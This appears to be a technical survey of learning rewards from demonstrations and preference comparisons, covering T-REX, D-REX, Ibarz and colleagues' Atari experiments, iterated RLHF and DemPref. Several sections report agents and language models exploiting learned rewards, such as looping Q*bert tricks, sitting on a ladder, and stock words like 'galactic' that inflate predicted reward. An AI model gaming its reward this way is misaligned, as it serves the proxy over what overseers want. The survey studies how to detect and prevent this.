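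Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, using one expert trajectory mixed with 99 random ones. An older method, which copies a demonstrated action only if it scores higher than the policy's action on a single estimate, did worse than learning without demonstrations. SPReD kept learning efficiently, but in the tasks requiring the most dexterity, the demonstrations sometimes slowed the later stages of learning.

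These agents received the true reward. With a learned reward, the weights would be only as reliable as the reward model. In Private Eye, where ordinary comparisons produced misleading rewards, the agent might wrongly rate its own choices above the expert's.

Researchers who train language models face a similar choice. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a stronger model's answers while also improving it by reinforcement learning. Gradually reducing the weight on imitation worked better than imitating first and then switching to reinforcement learning, but the model still fully adopted the expert's long-winded style. They therefore also weighted each word or word fragment by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives it. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so the model learns little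 from text that it already predicts or that is very unlike its own. Unlike SPReD, this rule does not estimate whether the expert's choice is better.

### Ranking demonstrations instead of copying them

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues presented in 2019, fits a reward model to a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best. It then trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward rather than to imitate the demonstrator.

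Suppose a beginner records three games of Breakout and breaks 5, 10 and 20 bricks. An agent that imitates these games would aim for 20 bricks at best. A reward of one point per brick explains why the third game was better than the first two, and an agent trained to maximize it would aim to break many more bricks than the beginner did.

The loss uses the same Bradley–Terry model as the 2018 method. If S_i and S_j are the total predicted rewards of two trajectories, and the demonstrator ranks trajectory j above trajectory i (written τ_i ≺ τ_j), then:

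$$L = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \ln \frac{e^{S_j}}{e^{S_i}+e^{S_j}}$$

A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, since no other behaviour could earn more, but not with a ranking, because it gives every trajectory the same total. For each ranked pair, the predicted probability that the better trajectory wins is then one half, and the loss is 0.693. A reward function that scores the better trajectory 2 points higher reduces this loss to 0.127, so training moves away from the all-zero solution.

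*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, proves a more general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Correct comparisons between all trajectories rule out every reward function that optimal demonstrations rule out, and some others. Demonstrations show that the best trajectory is better than the rest, but they don't show which of two imperfect trajectories is better.

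Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network on screen images. T-REX therefore cuts the demonstrations into partial trajectories of 50 to 100 observations and trains on 6,000 pairs of them. Each partial trajectory is given the rank of the game it came from. Some labels are wrong because a poor game can contain a good passage. With thousands of pairs, the model can still learn what generally distinguishes better games.

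The excerpt from the better game must also start no earlier than the one from the worse game. Otherwise, the program might compare the opening of a good game with a later stage of a bad one. Brown and colleagues found that this rule improved performance, and suggest it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. In Enduro, the agent scored no points when trained on short excerpts, so they used whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

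### How T-REX performed

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game. The demonstrators were programs saved at different stages of training on the true score. In the main tests, that score also determined the ranking of the demonstrations. The table shows the results beside those of the full 2018 method.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration in 2018 | Full 2018 method |
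|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 | 500 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Not tested | Not tested |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in every game except Hero, and more than doubled its score in four games. In Breakout, the reward model predicted the highest reward for a screen with many bricks missing and the lowest for one with an intact wall. It had evidently learned something about the aim of the game from the ranking that it had not learned from automatic labels.

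An agent can score highly even when its reward model has not captured the goal of the game. In Q*bert, predicted rewards matched the true score poorly when play was better than the demonstrations. The agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long, close games.

T-REX also tolerated errors in the ranking. With Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performance held up reasonably well until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues then paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, and used the most common of six answers as the label for each pair. The labels matched the true order 59 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Beamrider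 it did slightly better than with the true ranking, although 37 percent of the labels were wrong. In Enduro, which had the least accurate labels, it scored almost nothing.

The failures were mostly in games with mazes and several competing goals. With recordings by human novices, T-REX scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 in Ms. Pac-Man, while the best novice scored 2,600 and 1,360. This may be partly because T-REX uses demonstrations only to learn a reward. Its policy starts from scratch and must find its own way through the maze, whereas the 2018 agents began by copying the expert's route.

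Researchers disagree about how far such a method can go beyond its data. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, a 2025 paper on demonstrators with physical constraints, describes T-REX as recovering near-optimal actions that the demonstrations already contain. That description does not fit Breakout, where the agent scored seven times as much as the best demonstration. It fits HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, somewhat better. In the worst set of demonstrations, the robot crawled up to 12.5 units. T-REX learned from these to crawl faster and covered 46.9 units, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.

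### Was T-REX's criticism of the 2018 method fair?

Brown and colleagues objected that the 2018 method needs thousands of comparisons during training and a record of the demonstrator's actions. They also argued that the margin loss is why its agents often play much worse than the demonstrator.

The practical objections are sound. T-REX can learn from video alone, and it needs at most 66 comparisons, all made before the policy starts training. Brown and colleagues understate the difference in comparisons. They count 3,400 for the 2018 agents, but the scores they quote come from runs with 6,800.

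The margin loss favours the expert's actions, so it can stop an agent from surpassing the expert. This objection holds for Enduro but not for most of the other games. It does not readily explain the very low score in Seaquest, because a faithful copy of the expert would have scored far higher. In Montezuma's Revenge, weakening the margin loss made the agent worse.

Brown and colleagues also compare how often each method surpassed its best demonstration: seven games out of eight for T-REX and three out of nine for the 2018 method. This comparison favours T-REX, because by their own calculation the 2018 demonstrations were on average 38 times better. A follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, shows why this matters. They prove that a policy trained on a learned reward will beat the demonstrator if:

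$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the best possible return J* minus the demonstrator's return J_D. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.01, the second term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short by more than 2 even if the trained policy behaves perfectly. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for such errors. The expert was also fairly weak in the three games where the 2018 agents surpassed their best demonstration.

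In absolute terms, T-REX scored higher in three of the seven shared games, and the 2018 method scored higher in the other four. T-REX used much worse demonstrations and a quarter as much play. But its scores are from the best of three runs, while the 2018 scores are averages over three runs.

Unlike the 2018 method, T-REX also needs demonstrations that differ in quality. The expert's five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge had nearly equal scores, so ranking them would reveal little about what earns points. The Breakout recordings, with scores from 17 to 79, would suit T-REX better. Because T-REX fixes its reward before the policy starts training, no annotator can object if the agent finds a trick like the one in Q*bert.

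### Making the rankings automatically

The 2019 follow-up introduces D-REX, an algorithm that does not need ranked demonstrations. It trains an imitator by behavioural cloning, then makes the imitator play with increasing amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, one action in four is random. On the assumption that more noise makes play worse, D-REX ranks the games by noise level and passes them to T-REX.

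For Atari, Brown and colleagues used ten demonstrations and five noise levels, from 0.02 to fully random play, with 20 games at each level. This gives 4,000 ranked pairs of games without any human judgement. In theory, far fewer could be enough, since ten comparisons would eliminate about 99.9 percent of possible reward functions if each were a random constraint. Rankings based on noise are not random constraints, but they cover varied behaviour.

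D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (seven Atari games and two simulated robots). It scored 7,220 in Beamrider, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration, and 95 in Breakout, compared with 59. It failed in Pong, scoring −9.5 while the demonstrations averaged 3.7. Its largest gain, in Q*bert, came from a known loophole in the game. D-REX's scores are from the best of three runs.

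The gains might arise because noisy players die sooner, so the reward model could learn only to reward survival. Brown and colleagues tested this by training agents that received one point for every step they stayed alive. D-REX did better than these agents in every Atari game except Pong.

D-REX's automatic ranking relies on behavioural cloning, so it needs the demonstrator's actions, as the 2018 method does but T-REX does not. The imitator must also play clearly better than chance, or the added noise will not make it noticeably worse.

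### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking gives the order of the demonstrations but not the size of the differences. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, a 2020 paper, points out that D-REX treats noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent exactly like 0, 50 and 100 percent, although play with 1 percent noise should be almost as good as play with none. It proposes letting the agent interact with the environment to measure how performance falls as noise increases.

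Rankings are also of little use when demonstrators are equally good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps those that satisfy all the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied demonstrators, this can identify suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which the error of a ranking method like T-REX stays fixed while their own method's error becomes as small as desired. However, somebody has to supply the limits, which may be harder than saying which of two games was better.

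In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) applied the ranking idea to robots on a much larger scale. They trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. The model learned to estimate progress in successful demonstrations and to pick the better of two trajectories. The researchers generated the comparisons automatically, for instance by ranking a success above a failure at the same task, or a normal video above one in which part of the action runs backwards. They showed the model eight frames from each video so that it couldn't judge quality by length.

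These labels resemble the automatic labels of 2018 but are based on stronger evidence. Robometer's program labels clips according to which attempt succeeded and which failed, or according to where it has reversed part of a video, while the 2018 program used only which clip came from the expert.

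## How far could the learned reward be trusted?

A reward model trained on the oracle's answers tracked the game score reasonably well on the agent's own play in most of the nine games. Reward models trained on people's answers were less reliable. In three games, a new agent trained without further comparisons learned the wrong behavior, even from a successful reward model.

### Four sources of failure

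The agent trains on predicted reward, but Ibarz and colleagues evaluated it by the game score. They distinguish four possible reasons for a poor score:

- The reward model fits the annotator's answers badly.
- The agent fails to maximise the predicted reward.
- The annotator makes mistakes.
- The annotator wants something other than a high score.

To separate these causes, they froze a trained agent and its reward model, then plotted the true reward against the predicted reward for many stretches of play. One set of plots sums the rewards over 25 agent steps, the length of a clip, and the other sums them over 1,000 steps, or about 67 seconds. If the two rewards differ only by a change of scale and an added constant, all the points lie on a straight line.

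Each plot shows one reward model trained on the oracle's answers and one trained on people's. If the oracle model's points lie close to a line but the agent still scores badly, the learning algorithm is the likely problem. If only the human model's points stray from the line, the problem is the human answers. Further experiments with deliberate errors in the oracle's answers help to distinguish human mistakes from a difference in aims.

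### Enduro and Q*bert

In Enduro, the reward model seemed to fit the labels worse than in any other game. Its cross-entropy loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. Yet the predicted reward matched the score well, especially over 1,000 steps, whether people or the oracle provided the labels.

The contrast arises because the oracle often prefers one of two nearly identical clips in this game. The reward model failed to predict many of these choices, but it learned to recognise events that cost the player many points, such as crashes, and that was enough to train an agent to drive well.

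In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. Over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the one trained on the oracle's answers did. Over 1,000 steps, both matched the score well. The low score was therefore probably due more to the learning algorithm than to the reward. DQfD also fell far short of the demonstrator when it trained on the exact score.

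The plots favour the oracle in two ways. Ibarz and colleagues chose the oracle's most successful run but had only one run with human answers. The oracle's models also learned from automatic labels, which the human experiments did not use.

### Why comparisons convey size poorly

The oracle's answers show which clip scored higher but not by how much, which contributed to the failure in Seaquest. The Bradley–Terry model can infer the size of a difference in reward only from how consistently the annotator chooses. If an annotator prefers one kind of clip 73 percent of the time, the fitted difference is about 1. At 95 percent, it is about 3. The oracle always prefers the higher score, whether the margin is 1 point or 90, so its consistency doesn't indicate the size of the difference.

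The reward model can still learn the sizes of rewards from a chain of comparisons. Predicted rewards add up over a clip, so if a clip with one bonus is preferred to a clip with five kills, the bonus must be worth more than five kills. But this only works if the agent produces both clips and the program pairs them for comparison.

### What went wrong with human answers

The human contractors labelled clips only on the full and half schedules. Each condition had one run, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary by chance.

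Human feedback did better than the oracle's only in Beamrider. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the annotators rewarded useful steps before they earned any points (*reward shaping*). In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, similar attempts at shaping produced rewards that did not match the score.

In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The restart after a dropped ball offers an easy hit, so the agent sometimes gained predicted reward by letting the ball drop. In Pong, additional human answers improved the score significantly, while very few answers from the oracle were enough to teach the game.

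In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths, although the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The annotators may not have been careless, because their instructions drew on the 2017 ones, which also treated deaths as bad. The oracle's penalty applied only at the end of a game, which includes several lives.

Annotators also made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the oracle similar error rates, performance fell little in most games but severely in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes alone therefore probably do not explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong.

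Rare rewards are a likely reason. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of clips contain a reward, only about 10 of the first 500 pairs are informative and the rest are ties. An annotator who wrongly picks a winner in 5 percent of those ties adds about 25 false preferences, more than twice the number of informative ones. The reward model's error allowance offers limited protection. It allows for one random answer in ten, but half of those are right by chance, so it covers only 5 percent wrong answers when one clip is better.

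A NIPS reviewer asked whether the annotators were inexperienced or whether people in general are bad at giving this kind of feedback. The reviewer worried that the second explanation would make the method less useful. Ibarz and colleagues did not compare novices with experienced annotators, so their results leave the question open.

### Reward pits

In the hard-exploration games, the annotators preferred clips that looked like exploration. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

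Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a small reward for progress can have this effect. Their example has a common state, an intermediate state and a goal state. The agent normally spends a long time in the common state before it can move to the intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, where it receives a large reward and returns to the common state.

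Suppose reaching the goal gives 20 points, each step in the intermediate state gives −1, and the agent waits 100 steps on average in the common state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 1 point for each step in the intermediate state, a full cycle earns 21 predicted points, or about 0.21 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 predicted point per step, so the agent stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

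The trap requires an agent that cannot reach the goal often but can easily stay in a state that merely leads towards it. Marklund and colleagues also show that comparisons can create the misleading reward when people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next, but the learning algorithm assumes that they judge only what they see. They prove that, with enough comparisons of single transitions from the same state, the learned reward equals the expected future value, up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

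Instructing the contractors to judge only the visible outcome should reduce this problem. But they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be going somewhere, which suggests that they did not always follow the instructions.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether a finished reward model could train an agent without further answers. For each game, they froze the reward model from the best full-schedule run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

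The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though its own reward model had learned from all the comparisons before training began. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the true score collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues describe two of the loopholes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to the key. In Private Eye, it paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses.

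The paper explains the ladder and the pacing as rewards for progress, like those in its three-state example. However, the frozen models came from experiments with several runs, so they were trained on the oracle's answers, which do not take into account what might happen next. The reward model could instead have learned to reward progress from clips that end with the agent taking the key, because training raises the predicted reward for every screen in such a clip, including those on the ladder. Automatic labels could add to the effect by favouring screens along the expert's route.

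Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing. Suppose taking the key should earn a reward of 1, but the model predicts 0.1 for each of the ten screens before it. An agent that walks past these screens and takes the key collects a total of 1, as it should. An agent that stops on one of them collects 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 with the discount factor of 0.99.

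This also shows why a good alignment plot is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise. Over 1,000 steps of normal play, the early rewards and the real ones add up to the same total, so the points lie close to the line. The plots cover only the play of an agent that trained alongside the reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge, the oracle's model aligned well with the real reward on that play, but a new agent could still exploit it.

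### How new comparisons close a loophole

When labelling continues, an exploit appears in the clips once it takes up a noticeable share of the agent's play. The annotator prefers clips of useful behaviour, so the reward model lowers its predicted reward for the exploit. Even a tie helps, because it trains the model to predict no more reward for standing on the ladder than for ordinary play. DQfD then applies the corrected reward to its stored experience as well.

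Because clips are selected at random, how often this correction happens depends on how common the exploit is. If a fraction f of clips shows the exploit, a pair contains exactly one such clip with probability 2f(1 − f). The last column below assumes five comparisons per iteration, the rate at the end of the full schedule.

| Share of clips showing the exploit | Chance that a pair contrasts it with other play | Contrasting pairs per iteration |
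|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.1 |

Once the agent uses an exploit almost all the time, the exploit is hard to correct because most new pairs show it in both clips. Older annotations remain in the buffer and may help, but only if they cover similar screens. Human annotators also respond late because their sessions are about six hours apart.

Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily during online training while the predicted reward rose. These drops were more common when the labels contained errors.

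### Does online feedback prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the preference feedback was frozen. They concluded that keeping a human in the training loop is effective at preventing it in Atari games. The frozen-reward test supports the claim that new comparisons help, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion about human annotators.

The large difference appeared in only three of the nine games. The main comparison also used an oracle that judges clips immediately and without error. The test changed both the supply of labels and the agent, because the frozen model had to train a new agent. Stopping the comparisons halfway through a run and keeping the same agent would have better isolated the effect of the labels.

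In the experiments with real annotators, agents still fell into reward pits or dropped the ball to get an easy hit, even though labels kept arriving throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues classify these failures as misaligned reward models. For a user who wants the agent to make progress or win, the result is much the same as reward hacking, because the predicted reward encourages useless behaviour and further labels do not correct it.

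The method also depends on annotators recognising an exploit from a 1.7-second clip. An agent pacing under a window could look like a detective searching for a suspect, and the annotator would need a longer clip to see that the agent never does anything else.

Another limitation, which Leike and colleagues point out in their research programme, is that feedback on an agent's behaviour can correct a loophole only after the agent has used it. This is acceptable in a game, where a failed attempt does no harm, but not for a robot that could injure someone. They propose asking people about hypothetical outcomes before they occur, though they note that realistic videos of situations the agent has never visited might be very hard to generate.

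### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments with repeated labelling suggest that new labels can greatly reduce the exploitation of a learned reward, but the effect depends on the quality of the labels, the behaviour they compare and how the reward model learns from them.

The clearest success comes from *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to solve maths problems. With a frozen reward model, accuracy collapsed after about 120 training steps, but it held up when the reward model was updated throughout training. However, the labels used for those updates were unusually reliable. A program selected correct solutions by checking the final answer, and in a preliminary test 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right. A second language model then rewrote correct solutions so that they ended in a wrong answer. Most tasks that need human preferences have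 no comparable way to check whether an answer is right.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a case closer to the 2018 method, in which each round of labels covers the latest policy's output. They trained a small language model to follow instructions over four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. The gap between the predicted and true reward narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after three, and the policy still exploited the learned reward to some extent after the fourth.

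They found that keeping all earlier comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues had done, worked best. But continuing from the latest policy, as the Atari agents also did, was risky because policies that had learned to exploit the reward were hard to recover. Restarting from the original model in each round was more reliable. Ibarz and colleagues updated the Atari reward model after each of 500 short iterations, which may have caught exploits before they became entrenched.

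Retraining the reward model can even reinforce its errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the feedback loop in which a policy generates the data for its next reward model. In a simulation with a known best action, the policy first moved towards that action, then drifted away as it exploited errors in the reward model. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true goal, and a larger reward model helped considerably.

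Their remedy accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the reward model. One version compares the reward model's predictions before and after retraining, since a drop suggests that the model had overrated an answer. In a test with a small language model, a judge preferred this version's answers to those from standard retraining in 55 percent of cases, excluding ties. A version with access to the simulated annotator's true preferences reached 63 percent, so much of the possible benefit depended on information that a real system would lack.

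New labels also produced unstable results outside language models. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a version of the 2017 preference method that kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed. They used four simulated control tasks that had already produced reward hacking: pandemic policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes. In several tasks, performance fluctuated or declined as labels accumulated, because small changes in the learned reward caused large changes in behaviour.

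Their own method starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction. Each comparison pairs the current policy with a separate reference policy, so there is always a contrast, even if the current policy has come to rely on an exploit. When the existing reward ranks a pair wrongly, the training objective favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. This avoids rewarding everything the reference policy does, which is a risk with the Atari method's automatic labels.

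The repaired rewards were more stable in three of the four tasks and matched or beat the alternatives in all four by the end. The method worked even with a random reference policy. But the annotator was again a simulation based on the true reward, and it compared whole trajectories instead of short clips. In the insulin task, prolonged training on the finished reward eventually worsened performance.

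Some exploits are hard to detect in any single comparison. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on fixed preference reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The predicted reward kept rising, while the score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither habit need look wrong in one answer, so the problem becomes obvious only across many.

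Baldo and colleagues therefore had another language model examine batches of answers every five training steps and write penalties for suspicious patterns. With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80. They also retrained the reward model on the exploits they had discovered, but the policy still hacked it. Adding the evolving penalties again improved the results.

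## How do robotics methods put both kinds of feedback into one posterior?

DemPref, the robotics method from 2019, keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after every demonstration and every answer to a comparison. Both are used as evidence about the same unknown reward, whereas the Atari method used demonstrations mainly to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model. The distribution that takes all the evidence into account is called the posterior.

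### A simpler reward for a physical robot

Palan and colleagues wanted to limit the time people spent on a physical robot. They also wanted each user to teach the robot their own preferences, so every new user has to supply new feedback. In their user study, each person gave DemPref one demonstration and answered 15 questions.

To learn from so little feedback, DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

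$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \cdots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi)$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, and each feature Φ is a number that a program can calculate from it. In one task, a robot arm reaches for a goal. The features are the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from an obstacle. Palan and colleagues gave their simulated user the weights −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9 for these features, so the reward is highest when the gripper stays near the goal, low over the table and far from the obstacle. The robot has to learn only these three weights, whereas the Atari method had to train a neural network as its reward model.

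DemPref limits the weight vector w to a length of at most 1. Without this limit, the robot could not distinguish strong preferences from consistent answers, because doubling every weight changes the predicted choices in the same way as making the person more consistent. Before any feedback, DemPref treats all weight vectors within the limit as equally likely.

### The likelihood of each kind of feedback

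The robot uses Bayes' rule to update this initial belief, called the prior. It multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the likelihood of the feedback, which is the probability that a person with those weights would have given that feedback.

For demonstrations, DemPref uses the Boltzmann model, in which people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with a higher reward:

$$P(\xi_D \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta_D\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_D)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi} e^{\beta_D\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi)}$$

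When the rationality coefficient β_D is zero, the person picks a trajectory at random, and when it is high, they almost always pick one of the best. The normaliser Z(w) is a sum over every trajectory the robot could perform, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood of a choice between two trajectories has the same form, but its denominator contains only the two options:

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred} \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_2)}}$$

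This is the Bradley–Terry model from the Atari work with a rationality coefficient added. The posterior is the product of the prior and all the likelihoods:

$$P(w \mid \text{all feedback}) \propto P(w) \times \prod_i P(\xi_i \mid w) \times \prod_j P(q_j \mid Q_j, w)$$

Each ξ_i is a demonstration, and q_j is the answer to question Q_j. Multiplying the terms assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's weights. This is only roughly true if the person gets better at steering the robot or tires of answering questions.

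No simple formula describes the resulting distribution, so the program represents it by a large sample of weight vectors. Bıyık and colleagues drew the sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a random change to the weights and tends to accept changes that make them more probable. The algorithm uses only the ratio of two weight vectors' probabilities, so any factor that is the same for all weight vectors cancels out.

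### The missing normaliser

The normaliser Z(w) does not cancel out, because it depends on the weights. The published update leaves it out anyway:

$$P(w \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(w)\, e^{\beta_D\, w\cdot\sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)}$$

Both DemPref papers describe the demonstration likelihood as proportional to the exponential. That is correct for comparing trajectories under the same weights, but the posterior compares weights for the same trajectory. Bıyık's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, extends this work and uses the same shortened formula.

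Z(w) would take a lot of computation, since it covers every movement the robot could make and changes with every weight vector. But it also contains essential information about what else the person could have done.

Suppose, for example, that a person cares about only one of two features, so the weights are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with prior probability 1/2. Only two trajectories are possible, with features (3, 1) and (3, 0), and the person demonstrates the first. Both rationality coefficients are 1.

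The two trajectories have the same value for the first feature, so the demonstration is no evidence that the person values that feature. A person with weights (1, 0) would be indifferent and demonstrate the first trajectory with probability 0.5. A person with weights (0, 1) would do so with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.73. The exact posterior probability of (0, 1) is therefore 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50) = 0.59.

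The shortened update uses only the demonstrated trajectory. It gives a score of e³ to (1, 0) and e¹ to (0, 1), so the probability of (1, 0) is e³ / (e³ + e) = 0.88. The robot therefore assigns a high probability to the person wanting more of a feature they could not change.

Now the person says they prefer a trajectory with features (0, 1) to one with features (1, 0). This answer has likelihood 0.73 under weights (0, 1) and 0.27 under weights (1, 0), so it multiplies the odds in favour of weights (0, 1) by e, or about 2.7.

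| Feedback so far | Exact probability of (0, 1) | Shortened probability of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Demonstration | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Demonstration and one answer | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Demonstration and two such answers | 0.92 | 0.50 |

After one answer, the shortened posterior still gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.73. The second answer only brings that back to even odds, so the robot has used two questions to undo the demonstration's effect.

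The effect of the omission depends on how the designer measures the features. A raw distance is never negative, so under the shortened update a demonstration can only raise its weight, even if the person moved the gripper as close to the goal as possible. Measuring each feature relative to its average over the possible trajectories removes most of the error. In the example, the average is (3, 0.5), and subtracting this average changes the demonstrated features to (0, 0.5). The shortened update then gives (0, 1) a probability of 0.62, close to the exact 0.59.

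A small rationality coefficient also reduces the error from the missing normaliser. Palan and colleagues used 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for choices. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 for demonstrations in most experiments. With 0.02, the shortened posterior in the example would give (1, 0) a probability of only 0.51, and a single answer would then raise the probability of (0, 1) to 0.72. However, the robot also learns very little from a good demonstration. Both papers describe the coefficient as a measure of how noisy the demonstrations are, not as a safeguard against this error. Its effect also depends on the scale of the features, so 0.02 may give demonstrations little weight in one task and substantial weight in another.

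### Why volume removal can choose useless questions

After the demonstrations, the robot generates pairs of trajectories and asks which one in each pair the person prefers. Ibarz and colleagues picked their clips at random, but the robot asks only 15 questions, so each one needs to be informative.

Palan and colleagues used a method called volume removal. An answer multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the likelihood of that answer. Before the program rescales the results, they add up to less than 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. If the robot expects the first answer with probability p, that answer leaves a volume of p and removes 1 − p. The second answer removes p. The expected removal is therefore:

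$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p = 0.5. Palan and colleagues instead maximised the smaller of the two removals, which also peaks at p = 0.5. Either way, the robot searches for questions whose answers are equally likely under its model.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this goal has a basic flaw, because a question can get the highest possible score without teaching the robot anything. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The choice model gives each option a probability of one half whatever the weights are, so p = 0.5 and the question gets the highest score. But either answer halves the probability of every weight vector, so the posterior is unchanged after rescaling.

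Volume removal nevertheless worked in earlier experiments, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. The search usually stops at a question that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Such questions can be informative, and a perfect optimiser might have done worse.

Questions with different options can have a similar problem. Suppose a robot knows only that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would split this range in half by asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Hardly anyone could see the difference, so the answer would be nearly random.

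### Choosing questions by information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* replaces volume removal with information gain, which also takes into account how uncertain the person will be:

$$\text{gain} = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w, Q)\right]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer q. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the posterior. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily.

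The table compares three questions for a robot that assigns equal probability to the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a rationality coefficient of 1.

| Features of the two options | Robot's uncertainty, bits | Person's uncertainty, bits | Information gain, bits | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| (0, 5) and (5, 0) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

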